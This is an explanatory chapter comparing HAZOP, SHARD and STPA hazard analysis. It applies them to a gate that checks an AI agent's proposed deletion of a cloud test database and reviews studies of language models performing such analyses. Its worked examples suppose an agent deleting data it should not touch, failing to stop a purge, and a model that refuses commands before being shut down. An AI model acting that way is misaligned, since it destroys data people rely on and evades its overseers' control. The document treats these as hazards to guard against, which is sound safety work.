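A solver can report that some unnamed system might still read from `orders-test`, but a person has to think of the finance team. Chemical engineers use the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to prompt people to think of such things. A team works through a design piece by piece and uses a short list of guidewords, such as NO, MORE and REVERSE, to imagine how each piece could depart from what its designers intended. HAZOP was a tentative idea in the early 1970s, and *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) describes it as almost universally accepted today.

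The guidewords are few and fixed, so a team can apply all of them to every part of a design and know that it has finished. The team will then have considered every combination on its list, but it may still have missed something that could go wrong.

### How a study runs

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. In 1963, three people there spent three days a week for four months studying the design of a new phenol plant. They first asked about alternatives to each part of the design, and later switched to deviations from it. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI wanted a more formal technique because the quality of its existing reviews depended too much on who was on the team.

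The team first divides the system into nodes, each small enough to have one clear purpose. A node might be the pipe that feeds solvent from a tank to a reactor. The team writes down the intention of the node, lists the parameters that matter (flow, temperature, pressure, composition) and combines each parameter with each guideword. The standard list has seven:

| Guideword | Meaning | Example for the solvent pipe |
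|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intention is achieved | No solvent flows |
| MORE | A quantity is too high | Too much flows |
| LESS | A quantity is too low | Too little flows |
| AS WELL AS | Something additional happens | Water enters with the solvent |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention is achieved | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
| REVERSE | The opposite happens | Liquid flows back into the tank |
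| OTHER THAN | Something else happens instead | A different liquid flows |

Guideword lists for systems where timing matters add EARLY and LATE for clock time, and BEFORE and AFTER for the order of events.

For each combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow from it, and which safeguards already exist. For example, reverse flow might occur if the pump stops while the reactor is under pressure. Chemicals from the reactor would then flow back into the tank unless a one-way valve stops them. If the team thinks the valve is not enough, it records a follow-up action. Reviewing a medium-sized plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes around 40 meetings.

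### A full grid can still have gaps

The nodes, parameters and guidewords form a grid. Forty nodes, five parameters and seven guidewords give 40 × 5 × 7 = 1,400 cells, and a program can check that the team has dealt with all of them. But as with case coverage in a decision table, the check cannot reveal a parameter that nobody listed.

The guidewords themselves are harder to fault, since OTHER THAN covers whatever the other six leave out. But it completes the list only as a catch-all, just as "otherwise deny" completes a decision table. Any accident will fit under OTHER THAN afterwards, but a team using that guideword might not have thought of the accident beforehand.

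Even a cell that the team has discussed may cover several dangers. LESS flow could mean 70% of the normal rate or 20%, with quite different results. According to the consultancy Primatech, applying the guidewords produces only the deviations, and the team then has to brainstorm the causes.

American accident investigations have found omissions at each of these points. The workplace safety regulator OSHA cited Formosa Plastics for leaving out key guidewords for batch processes. At Sterigenics, which sterilises medical products, the analysts evaluated no explosion scenarios for explosive gas concentrations, and a plant exploded. At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the analysts missed a cause, a type of corrosion that eventually led to a fire. At BP's refinery in Texas City, the analysis left out startup, which is when the explosion there happened. All four teams could have filled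 in every cell of their own grids and still made these omissions.

### Five ways for an output to fail

Software engineers have tried to replace the open-ended guidewords with a classification they can argue is exhaustive. The best-known example is SHARD, which David Pumfrey and colleagues developed at the University of York in the 1990s. It treats each part of a program as providing a service to other parts, and considers five ways the service can fail: omission, commission, early, late and wrong value.

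The argument for these five starts with a specification that requires an output between times a and b, with a value in an acceptable set V.

- If nothing appears, that is an omission.
- If an output appears when none was due, that is a commission.
- If the output appears at time t, then t < a is early and t > b is late.
- If it appears on time with a value outside V, that is a wrong value.

The only remaining possibilities are that an acceptable output appeared on time when one was due, or that none appeared when none was due, and both are correct. An output either appears or it doesn't, a time falls before, within or after an interval, and a value is either in V or not. So every failure of a single output belongs to at least one of the five classes, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

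The proof requires a specification that states when an output is due and what values are acceptable. A brake controller that has to send a pressure reading every ten milliseconds has such a specification. For an agent told to keep the cloud bill down, nobody has listed the deletions that are due. Deleting a database that finance needs is a commission, but we can classify it that way only if we already know it shouldn't happen. In a related point about HAZOP for AI, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) says the idea of a deviation works "up to a point" for conventional systems because their scope is tight.

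The result also depends on which output one examines. Suppose the agent sends the command "delete `orders-test`" at the right time and with the right name, but the storage service also erases the backup because it is on the same volume. The command fits none of the five kinds of failure. The storage service's output, which is the set of data it erases, has a wrong value. The classification is exhaustive for both outputs, but somebody has to decide to examine the second one.

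The argument also applies only to single outputs, unless the specification covers sequences. If an agent relabels a production database and then deletes it, each output may be correct under the rules for that output.

### Running the guidewords over a deletion

The company with the cloud bill could hold a small HAZOP while it writes its checklist, long before the agent proposes anything. The team might include the engineer who runs the databases, somebody who knows the agent, and somebody from finance. They treat the deletion as a node and write down its intention: "delete the test database `orders-test`, and nothing else, once nobody needs it." These are some deviations they might come up with:

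| Guideword | Deviation | Effect on the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The deletion fails, but the agent records it as done | None |
| MORE | The command uses a name pattern that also matches `orders-test-eu` | New question: does the command name exactly one database? |
| AS WELL AS | The backup is on the same volume and disappears too | Q4 becomes: is there a backup less than 24 hours old on a different volume? |
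| PART OF | The database goes, but copies in other regions remain | None |
| REVERSE | A script recreates the database every night, and the agent deletes it every morning | None |
| OTHER THAN | The label is stale, and the database now serves customers | New question: has anyone confirmed the label since an application last connected? |
| BEFORE | The deletion runs ahead of a pending export | New question: is any job still due to read from this database? |
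| LATE | The deletion runs three days after the approval | Q5 becomes: did a named person approve within the last hour? |

Three deviations lead to new questions and two change existing ones. The other three are real problems that should be fixed outside the gate, for example by changing a script that keeps recreating the database.

The deviation for BEFORE shows why the team also needs to go through causes and safeguards. The export might run only once a month, so the database has no recent traffic, which is why the agent thought nobody was using it. If the deletion runs before the export, the export fails or produces an empty file that somebody trusts. If nobody opens the file for two weeks, the backup may have expired by then, so it isn't a reliable safeguard. The team therefore adds a question about jobs that still need the database. A program can answer it from the company's job scheduler,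 but only for jobs listed there. It would find the finance team's month-end report if the report ran from the scheduler, but not if it ran from a spreadsheet on somebody's laptop.

The results also depend on which part of the intention the team considers. AS WELL AS leads to the backup when the team applies it to the act of deleting. It leads to "test data as well as real orders", the case of the leftover customer orders, when the team applies it to the contents of the database. A team that considers only the act may therefore miss the leftover orders.

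No guideword leads naturally to the court order to preserve records. If the agent deletes the database despite the order, it does what the team intended, and the intention itself is harmful. The team would find this problem only if somebody had thought to include "lawfully" in the intention. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that tools such as HAZOP rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. Her method, STPA, starts from losses and considers commands that are hazardous even when the system carries them out correctly.

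### Guidewords for the gate's own questions

Choosing parameters is easy for a pipe, where flow and pressure are obvious ones, but much harder for software. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes the parameters from diagrams that the engineers have already drawn in UML, a standard notation. One kind describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. Another shows, in order, the messages that pass between the robot and a person.

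For conditions, HAZOP-UML uses six guidewords. The five questions of the gate are conditions that must hold before a deletion, so the six apply to them directly and give 5 × 6 = 30 deviations:

- NO: the gate does not evaluate the condition, say because the backup system is down.
- OTHER THAN: the gate finds the condition true when it is false, as with a stale label.
- AS WELL AS: the answer is right, but other, unexpected conditions are also true.
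- PART OF: the gate evaluates only part of the condition, or some conditions are missing.
- EARLY: the gate checks too soon, and the answer changes before the action.
- LATE: the gate checks after the action has begun.

Most of these are good prompts. EARLY, for example, applies to every question, and for Q1 it suggests that somebody might revoke the agent's credential between the check and the deletion. But AS WELL AS and PART OF mostly repeat the original problem. The team was already worried that some conditions were missing, and these guidewords don't indicate which ones.

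Guiochet reports figures from three robot projects that give a rough idea of how much the grid contributes to the analysis. For each project, one analyst studied the diagrams, a colleague revised the analysis, and robotics experts validated the results. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the diagrams | 91 | 52 | 122 |
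| Message deviations considered | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Deviations given a meaning | 589 | 163 | 87 |
| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 274 | 85 | 36 |
| Hazards found in the whole study | 21 | 16 | 28 |

The SAPHARI grid lists all 2,196 pairings of 122 messages with 18 guideword combinations. But its analyst gave a meaning to only 4% of the deviations, while the PHRIENDS analyst did so for 42%. Both projects involved a mobile robot with an arm that works near people in a factory, and Guiochet considers all three projects about equally complex. Some of the difference may come from the diagrams. SAPHARI also ended up with more hazards, so a low percentage isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Still, an empty cell might mean that there was nothing to find or that the analyst missed something, and the grid doesn't show which.

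The MIRAS robot helps frail patients stand up and walk. A safety analyst and robotics experts had listed its hazards in an earlier workshop. HAZOP-UML found all of those hazards and some new ones, including the risk that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Guiochet then analysed a third kind of diagram, showing the robot's modes of operation, which added 215 deviations but no new hazards.

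That is only weak evidence that little was left to find, because all the diagrams describe the same robot in much the same terms and none of them represents its surroundings. Guiochet gives the example of lighting, which could change both the deviations and their consequences. The method also leaves out ordinary machine hazards such as electrocution, which existing standards cover. Guiochet says it is impossible to demonstrate formally that the guidewords suffice, but then concludes from the three projects that they are sufficient to identify "all the major hazards". The comparison with the workshop doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because an analysis can be more thorough than another and still miss hazards that appear once the robot is in a hospital.

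### How much do studies miss?

In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas (1985) had analysts independently carry out parallel studies of the same plant. Suokas also compared the results of HAZOP and another method with other analyses and with records of real accidents. The studies produced a lot of valuable information but had obvious gaps. Suokas traced many of the omissions to the search procedure, which resembles "a heuristic rather than an algorithmic procedure". Two competent teams can therefore follow all the steps and produce different lists.

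In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected descriptions of 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a database. They judged which of the contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP, would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. The overall share of factors identified was 55%. It was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

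Later figures are similar. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) say in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that when researchers check after an incident whether anyone had predicted it, they commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

These figures are not failure rates for HAZOP, and they are biased in both directions. Plants usually fix the dangers a study finds, so the accidents that still happen are disproportionately the ones it missed, which makes the method look worse than it is. But Suokas and Pyy had to judge what a team would have identified, and people who know how an incident unfolded tend to find it foreseeable, which biases the figures in HAZOP's favor.

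The differences between the categories probably matter more than the overall figure. The month-end report is dangerous because finance depends on a database and the people who run the database don't know that. This is a problem of management and information, where the four methods did worst. An agent's gate has no physical equipment, and most of what could go wrong with `orders-test` falls into the two weaker categories.

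In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (2017), Cameron, Mannan and colleagues call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and state that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness. Pasman and Rogers agree in *HAZOP*, citing a critical review by Paul Baybutt, based on his own experience, of the many ways a study can fail. Pasman and Rogers conclude that even after a great deal of effort, a team can't be certain that it has defined all the important scenarios, so they recommend continuing to learn from upsets and near misses once the plant is running.

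### Language models as the team

A company that runs agents might well ask a language model to do the HAZOP, since a model doesn't get tired. Engineers have tried to automate the procedure since the 1980s. Only 10 to 30% of the scenarios from HAZID, one of the older rule-based systems, were correct and useful, though Pasman and Rogers note that other developers claim to have done much better. They also recall that Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers present when HAZOP began, admired some of the automated systems. But he warned that a serious hazard may depend on a condition that is not on the plant's drawings and that one member of the team happens to know about.

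Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant drawing and had each produce a full set of HAZOP worksheets. The models were versions of GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini that are now well behind the best. Their worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid, and the safeguards relied heavily on procedures for people to follow. A worksheet can therefore have the right form and vocabulary even when most of its scenarios are invalid, so a full grid is not good evidence of completeness.

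Newer systems can draft a HAZOP for a whole plant. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents designed an ammonia plant and drafted a HAZOP with 16 nodes, 67 deviations, 72 scenarios and 46 recommended actions. That is about four deviations per node, whereas combining seven guidewords with four parameters would give 28, many of them meaningless. Every entry is marked as an agent's proposal, and no human team has reviewed the draft yet, so the number of hazards it misses is unknown. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues had experts review a model's study of a portable water-production system for coverage, accuracy and usefulness, and concluded that current tools can assist with some of the work but that other parts still call for caution.

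The most informative recent test concerns cars and a method related to HAZOP. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 hazard analyses from industry. The models often described hazards plausibly, but their main failure in that part of the task was omitting context critical to the scenario. On a small manufacturing example, researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute, got better results from an off-the-shelf model by giving it a structured workflow and documents to consult, but the results were still less complete than what experts produced alone.

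These findings fit Kletz's warning. A model can cross every parameter with every guideword in minutes, without the omissions that boredom causes in people. But the month-end report is in neither the drawings nor the guidewords, so unless the model can search the company's schedules and messages, or ask somebody in finance, it has no more chance of finding the report than the solver did.

### A prompt for thought

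Defenders of HAZOP reply that it was never meant to guarantee completeness. The guidewords are there to stimulate ideas and start discussions, and the international standard for HAZOP calls for "intuition and good judgement" from the team. On this view, the seven words should be judged by whether a team finds more with them than without them, not by whether they cover every deviation. The comparison with the MIRAS workshop suggests that a team does find more with them.

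The reply is fair to the method, but it also means that a completed HAZOP is not proof that a checklist has no missing questions.

Some practitioners defend the results more strongly. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of these studies, says that a well-run HAZOP finds most accident scenarios before they happen, and nearly all of the major ones. It attaches several conditions, including a fully competent leader, an expert team and up-to-date drawings. The claim is hard to refute, because somebody can nearly always find a condition that a failed study didn't meet. But one condition, that the study cover operations such as startup, is easy to check in advance. The consultancy says that when its own studies have missed something, it was usually because the client hadn't agreed to study those operations. This explanation fits the Texas City accident, which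 happened during startup.

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, wanted analysts to know which types of hazard they had found and which they had not investigated. A HAZOP record can partly show this because it lists the nodes and modes of operation that the team covered. The company's record would show that its team considered the deletion on an ordinary day but not during a migration or an outage, which are a cloud system's closest equivalents to a plant startup.

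During an outage, an engineer might point the live shop at `orders-test` for an hour to keep sales going. The database would still be labelled "test", and last night's backup would be less than 24 hours old but would contain none of that hour's orders. If the team applied the guidewords to the deletion again with an outage in mind, they might well find this case under OTHER THAN, and could then add a question about whether any system that can connect to the database has an open incident.

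## What do the four STPA types of unsafe action cover?

Leveson has been developing System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at MIT since 2004. In STPA, analysts decide which losses matter and then look for commands that could lead to them, even if no part of the system has failed.

STPA sorts unsafe commands into four types. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) states that the four are "provably complete" and that no other category exists. This is true, but mostly because the analyst still has to do the hard part, which is working out the circumstances in which each command is unsafe. The four types therefore give someone writing a checklist for an agent less of the guarantee missing from HAZOP than the claim suggests.

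### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas give several examples of losses in which every part worked. In one, a rental car company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. During a ferry crossing, the cars moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Analysts who looked only for parts that might break would have missed this problem.

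An STPA study has four steps, shown here for the company with the cloud bill:

1. The analysts list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The company might list losing data that somebody needs, interrupting its online shop, and breaking the law. One hazard would then be that records covered by a court order no longer exist.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Here the engineers instruct the agent, the agent sends commands to the cloud service, and the service reports labels, traffic and backups.
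3. For each command in the diagram, they look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas define these as commands that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard".
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about, or how the system could fail to carry out a safe one properly.

The four types belong to the third step of STPA. The examples about an aircraft's automatic brakes come from the STPA handbook. The others are about a job that deletes old rows from a database in batches.

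| Type | Automatic brakes | Purge job |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | No braking after landing | The agent never purges customer data that the law requires it to erase |
| Given | Braking during a normal takeoff | The agent purges records under a court order |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too late after touchdown | The purge starts before an export has copied the rows |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | The purge continues after an engineer has connected the live shop to the database |

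Every entry has to state its context, since braking is dangerous on takeoff but necessary on landing. Leveson and Thomas also want each entry linked to a hazard. If an analyst thinks of an unsafe command that fits none of the hazards listed in the first step, that list is probably missing one.

The fourth step is a good source of questions for a gate. The agent may give an unsafe command because the information it needs is wrong, late or never collected, or because it misreads correct information. For example, the agent's belief that `orders-test` is idle is only as reliable as the traffic record it is based on.

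Some causes are harder to find this way because, as Leveson and Thomas note, a control structure doesn't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are. A database and a backup on the same volume have roughly this kind of relationship, so whoever writes the scenarios has to remember it.

### Why there is no fifth type

Leveson and Thomas don't give a proof alongside their claim, but it is easy to reconstruct. Take one command in one context. The controller's choice is either "none", if it withholds the command, or a pair (t, d), if it gives the command at time t for a duration d. Let S be the set of choices that don't lead to a hazard in this context. Any choice outside S is unsafe in exactly one of four ways:

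- The choice is "none", so the controller has withheld a command that was needed.
- The choice is (t, d), and S contains no pairs at all. Giving the command is unsafe whatever the timing.
- S contains some pairs, but none that starts at t. The command came too early, too late or out of order.
- S contains a pair that starts at t, but none that also has the duration d. The command stopped too soon or went on too long.

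These cases don't overlap, and together they cover everything outside S. A command to brake can also be too strong or too weak, but Leveson and Thomas count that under the second type, so no fifth type is needed.

The proof works for every possible S, so it holds even if the analysts are wrong about S or don't know what is in it. SHARD's five kinds of software failure are exhaustive for much the same reason, with a specification in place of S. Analysts using STPA don't need a specification of which deletions are due, but they have to know in which contexts a deletion is hazardous.

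The number of types is also partly a matter of taste. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) formalizes the method with only two types, "provided" and "not provided", and moves everything else into the context. For example, "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" becomes "the arm captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on". The second version is more useful to an engineer because they can check whether the thrusters are on. These two types are also complete, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't. A single type called "unsafe" would be complete too, because it covers every unsafe action by definition.

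STPA uses four types because they help people think. Thomas keeps "too early" and "too late" as separate headings because analysts find more causes of accidents that way, even though the other types could include them.

Early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long". It was added in 2011, after Thomas's more systematic procedure revealed hazardous commands that nobody had found before. The older list arguably covered these cases already, because when a command is applied too long, the command to stop it came late or never came. But analysts using that list had missed them, which is a reason for caution about claims that any set of headings is complete.

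Leveson and Thomas divide the second type further. A command may be unsafe in any form, or it may have a parameter that is too small, too large or in the wrong direction. This division suits braking commands, but the parameter of a deletion command is a name. Although a pattern that matches two databases is arguably "too large", the name of the wrong database is neither too large nor in the wrong direction. Deleting the wrong database still belongs to the second type, but the subdivision wouldn't prompt anyone to think of it.

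### The doors of a train

Thomas's procedure uses a table to work through contexts, instead of relying on free thinking. The example is a controller that opens and closes train doors. The three hazards are that the doors close on a person, that they open while the train is moving or away from a station, and that people can't get out in an emergency.

The analyst takes from these hazards the variables that matter for opening the doors: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform. Three variables with two values each give 2³ = 8 contexts. Some of them don't need separate treatment, so Thomas's table has five rows:

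| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Contexts | Is opening hazardous? | Is opening late hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | no | either | 2 | yes | yes |
| moving | yes | either | 2 | yes | yes |
| stopped | yes | either | 2 | no | yes |
| stopped | no | no | 1 | yes | yes |
| stopped | no | yes | 1 | no | no |

The contexts add up to eight, so the table covers every case. The second row also shows a difficulty, because opening the doors of a moving train is dangerous, but so is trapping people in a burning carriage. Thomas suggests solving this outside the door controller, by braking and letting passengers through to the next carriage.

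A second table covers the controller failing to open the doors. It adds a fourth variable, whether somebody is in the doorway, which makes 16 contexts, grouped into six rows. In one of the new contexts, the train is stopped at a platform with a person caught in the doorway, and not opening the doors is hazardous.

The first table also needs the doorway variable, although Thomas doesn't mention this. Its last row has "no" for opening late at a platform, but if the doors have closed on somebody, opening them late is surely hazardous, for the same reason as in an emergency. Thomas's summary of unsafe commands lists late opening only for emergencies. The consequences are small here, because a late command is also one that the controller has withheld for a while, and the second table covers that case. But the first table had no blank cell to show that a variable was missing and that one of its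 answers was wrong.

Thomas acknowledges that the procedure is "not infallible" and still relies on the analyst to identify the relevant variables and their values. Thomas argues that every method depends on this step and that it's better to do it openly than by accident.

The procedure offers some help with finding the relevant variables. The analyst starts from the wording of a hazard and breaks each variable in it down into the things that determine it. For a machine that treats tumours with protons, one hazard is that the beam hits a part of the patient it shouldn't. The two variables are the area about to be irradiated and the areas to protect. The first depends on the patient's position and the aim of the beam, and the patient's position depends on the table's position and how the patient is lying on it. At each level, somebody still has to know what determines each variable, but that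 question is narrower than "what could go wrong?"

This improves on older methods such as fault tree analysis, in which an analyst starts from an accident and works backwards through its possible causes. Thomas (2012), an earlier report with the same title as the thesis, points out that fault tree analysis has no way to check that all the causes are included and no rule for when to stop. One fault tree for an aircraft collision warning system left out the possibility that the air traffic controller doesn't notice an alert. A context table does have a stopping rule, at least for the variables in it.

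### A table for the database

The company can derive its variables from its own hazards. A deletion may remove data that somebody needs, so one variable is whether a backup would survive it. It may remove a database that a program depends on, so another is whether the database is still in use. It may also destroy records that a court has ordered the company to keep, so a third is whether such an order covers the data.

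| Court order applies | Still in use | Backup would survive | Contexts | Is deletion hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | either | either | 4 | yes |
| no | yes | either | 2 | yes |
| no | no | no | 1 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 1 | no |

The third row is a "yes" because, under STPA's worst-case assumption about the surroundings, somebody may turn out to need the data. Deletion is acceptable in only one of the eight contexts.

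Leveson and Thomas insist that a context describe the actual state of the system, not what a controller believes about it. The second column is therefore "still in use" rather than "labelled as production". Thomas adds that a controller must have information about every variable in the hazardous contexts, so the company can test its gate by checking whether each column has a question whose answer reveals its value. Q4 partly covers the backup. Q3 is about the label, a rough proxy for whether anything uses the database. None of the five questions concerns a court order, so the gate needs a sixth.

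The court order appears here because the company put "breaking the law" on its list of losses, not because HAZOP's guidewords led to it. Without that loss on the list, the table would have two variables and four contexts, and it would look just as finished. Similarly, in Thomas's analysis of the train example, leaving the doors shut at an ordinary stop counts as "not hazardous" because inconvenience to passengers is not a listed loss.

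Suppose the backups are encrypted and the only copy of the key is in a table of `orders-test`. The backup would survive the deletion, but nobody could read it. This case falls in the last row, where deletion is supposedly safe, so the company can examine all eight contexts and still miss the hazard. If an engineer adds "the key is stored elsewhere" as a fourth variable, the table has 16 contexts and the last row splits into a safe one and a hazardous one.

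A proof of domain-completeness has a slight advantage here, because its premise that the backup can be restored might lead someone to ask about the key. In a context table, an analyst can enter "no" without writing down why.

### Actions that nobody proposes

Half of STPA's tables concern commands that a controller fails to give. A gate can do nothing about these, however many questions are on its list, because it runs only when the agent proposes an action.

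Suppose the gate has approved the purge job for `orders-test`. An hour later, during an outage, an engineer connects the live shop to the database. The job is now deleting rows from a live system, and the agent should stop it. If the agent doesn't notice, or notices and does nothing, the gate has no tool call to examine.

Going through the four types gives a fairly exact picture of a gate's reach:

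| The command is | What the gate can do |
|---|---|
| given in the wrong context | refuse it |
| given too early | hold it until the right time |
| given too late | examine it once it is already late, when a refusal only adds to the delay |
| stopped too soon | refuse the command to stop, if stopping takes a command |
| applied too long | nothing at that point |
| withheld | nothing |

Even open-world completeness means only that no approved action does harm, so it wouldn't prevent harm from a command that the agent withholds. A gate could have this property while the company suffers a loss because its agent failed to act.

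The gate can partly address commands that go on too long by refusing to start any job that doesn't end by itself after, say, ten minutes. To continue, the agent has to propose a renewal, which the gate can check against the current facts. Running too long then requires an action the gate can check, rather than just a failure to stop. This works for a purge, which can pause without damage, but it would be a bad idea for a job that leaves the data inconsistent when it stops halfway.

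Nothing similar is available for an action that should have started and didn't. If the law requires the company to erase customer data by a certain date and the agent never proposes doing so, some other program or person has to notice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes an AI system in which a software engineer can shut down a running model with a "Kill Instance" command. The unsafe cases include never giving the command when the model has stopped responding in its chat interface, and giving it only after the model has refused commands several times. Both are failures of the engineer, so a gate on the model's own actions would not catch them.

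Refusing an action can also be an omission, as when the interlock at Warsaw withheld reverse thrust. Thomas gives the example of a valve in a nuclear power plant that isolates a steam generator. Operators should close it if a tube inside the generator ruptures, because otherwise radioactive coolant can escape. But closing it also removes a route for cooling the reactor. Thomas lists both closing the valve and leaving it open as hazardous when there is a rupture and the backup cooling is inadequate. Neither allowing nor blocking the closure is safe then, so a default-deny gate still leads to one of the two hazards. The analysis is useful because it shows that somebody should make sure the backup cooling works.

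### Comparisons with other methods

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write that in every evaluation against traditional methods, including HAZOP, it found all the causes the other methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. They refer readers to workshop presentations for the details.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a more careful test. It compared STPA with fault tree analysis and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider, one component at a time, how each could fail. The experiment did not include HAZOP.

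The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, applying the methods to different systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). After two hours of training in a method, the group had two hours to produce a shared list of software safety requirements.

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
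| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types found | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA was the most thorough method on both measures, but it took the longest. This contradicts the claim that STPA is cheaper, at least for beginners. The STPA groups might have taken even longer without the 120-minute limit, but they still reported slightly more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

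Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the measure in the first row "recall", which normally means the share of the true answers that a method finds. Here it is the share of everything that the three methods reported, so the three figures add up to 100%, and a requirement that all the groups missed has no effect on them. The experiment therefore supports the view that STPA finds more than the other two methods, but it can't show whether STPA found most of the requirements that existed.

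The second row may favour STPA slightly. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types of requirement partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which STPA analysts also use as a guide. They also develop software for STPA. There were three groups, so each method produced only three lists.

The best evidence would come from following a system for years and comparing its accidents with the original analysis. Diemert and Weber (2023) say in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* that such studies are difficult in practice, so researchers usually compare methods with one another.

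### Systems that change themselves

Ordinary STPA assumes that the commands in the control structure stay much the same. Diemert and Weber extend it to systems that change their own behaviour while running. One of their examples is a water heater with a second program that adjusts how strongly the heater reacts to temperature changes. The second program can also cause an accident, so it belongs in the control structure diagram.

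They sort the changes by how much engineers can know in advance:

- Type 0 changes don't affect any safety-critical function.
- Type I changes come from a fixed set of options, all of which are safe in any conditions.
- Type II changes also come from a fixed set, but whether an option is safe depends on the conditions at the time.
- Type III changes come from options that nobody could list, or show to be safe, beforehand.

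An agent that may only run a dozen approved scripts is close to Type II, and the questions on its gate are the conditions. An agent that writes its own scripts is Type III. Diemert and Weber list points for analysts to consider for each type. One point for Type II is that the system's information about its surroundings may be out of date, as with a stale label. For Type III, they add that the system may switch to a fail-safe state late or not switch at all, which is again a failure to act.

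They applied the method to the water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, and found 8, 29 and 45 unsafe control actions. They wrote only one or two loss scenarios for each action because there were too many possible combinations to list. They hope the points to consider will guarantee a minimum of coverage, and mention that analysts often worry whether they have thought of everything. They did not test whether different analysts would get the same results, or whether the extended method finds more than the original.

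*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses STPA to find hazards in agents' tool calls, then turns the resulting constraints into rules about where information may flow.

### Language models as the analysts

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, estimate that an STPA study of a small system with 20 commands can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Working through these is tedious for people, so it's natural to give the work to a language model.

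Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of the aircraft brakes from the *STPA Handbook*, along with the handbook's losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the scenarios correct and useful. In two earlier experiments with older models, about half of the output or less was correct.

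The high score for the scenarios is less impressive than it seems. The analysis was of aircraft brakes, but the handbook's list of hazards includes some from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One described a satellite that couldn't collect data because of a communication error. The judges still counted all 22 as correct and useful. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen it in training. Most importantly, the researchers fixed the number of answers in advance and scored only the answers they got, so the experiment didn't measure what the model missed.

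*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent a model from skipping any of the four types. The model first proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with either an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies.

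The researchers call this "completeness by construction", and the grid is complete for the commands it includes. But those commands depend on which controllers and commands the model listed in the earlier step. Five models analysed the same three systems (a car's emergency brakes, a medical pump and a drone's landing system), and the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. Every analysis included all four types for each command on its list. With four slots per command, 183 entries need about 46 commands, while 45 could come from as few as 11 or 12.

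A filled slot doesn't always mean that the model considered the case. For one model, eight answers broke off partway, and the software recorded those slots as "not applicable". A reviewer can find them in the software's log, but someone who checks only that the grid is full will miss them.

Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse itself. They searched the resulting analysis for signs of 21 principles for how such a tool should carry out an analysis and 8 for how people should govern it, such as keeping a record of every call to the model. With a stronger pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the analysis covered 18 of the 21 and all 8. With a weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it covered 12 and 3. The quality of the analysis depended heavily on the model, even though the slots were the same for both pairs.

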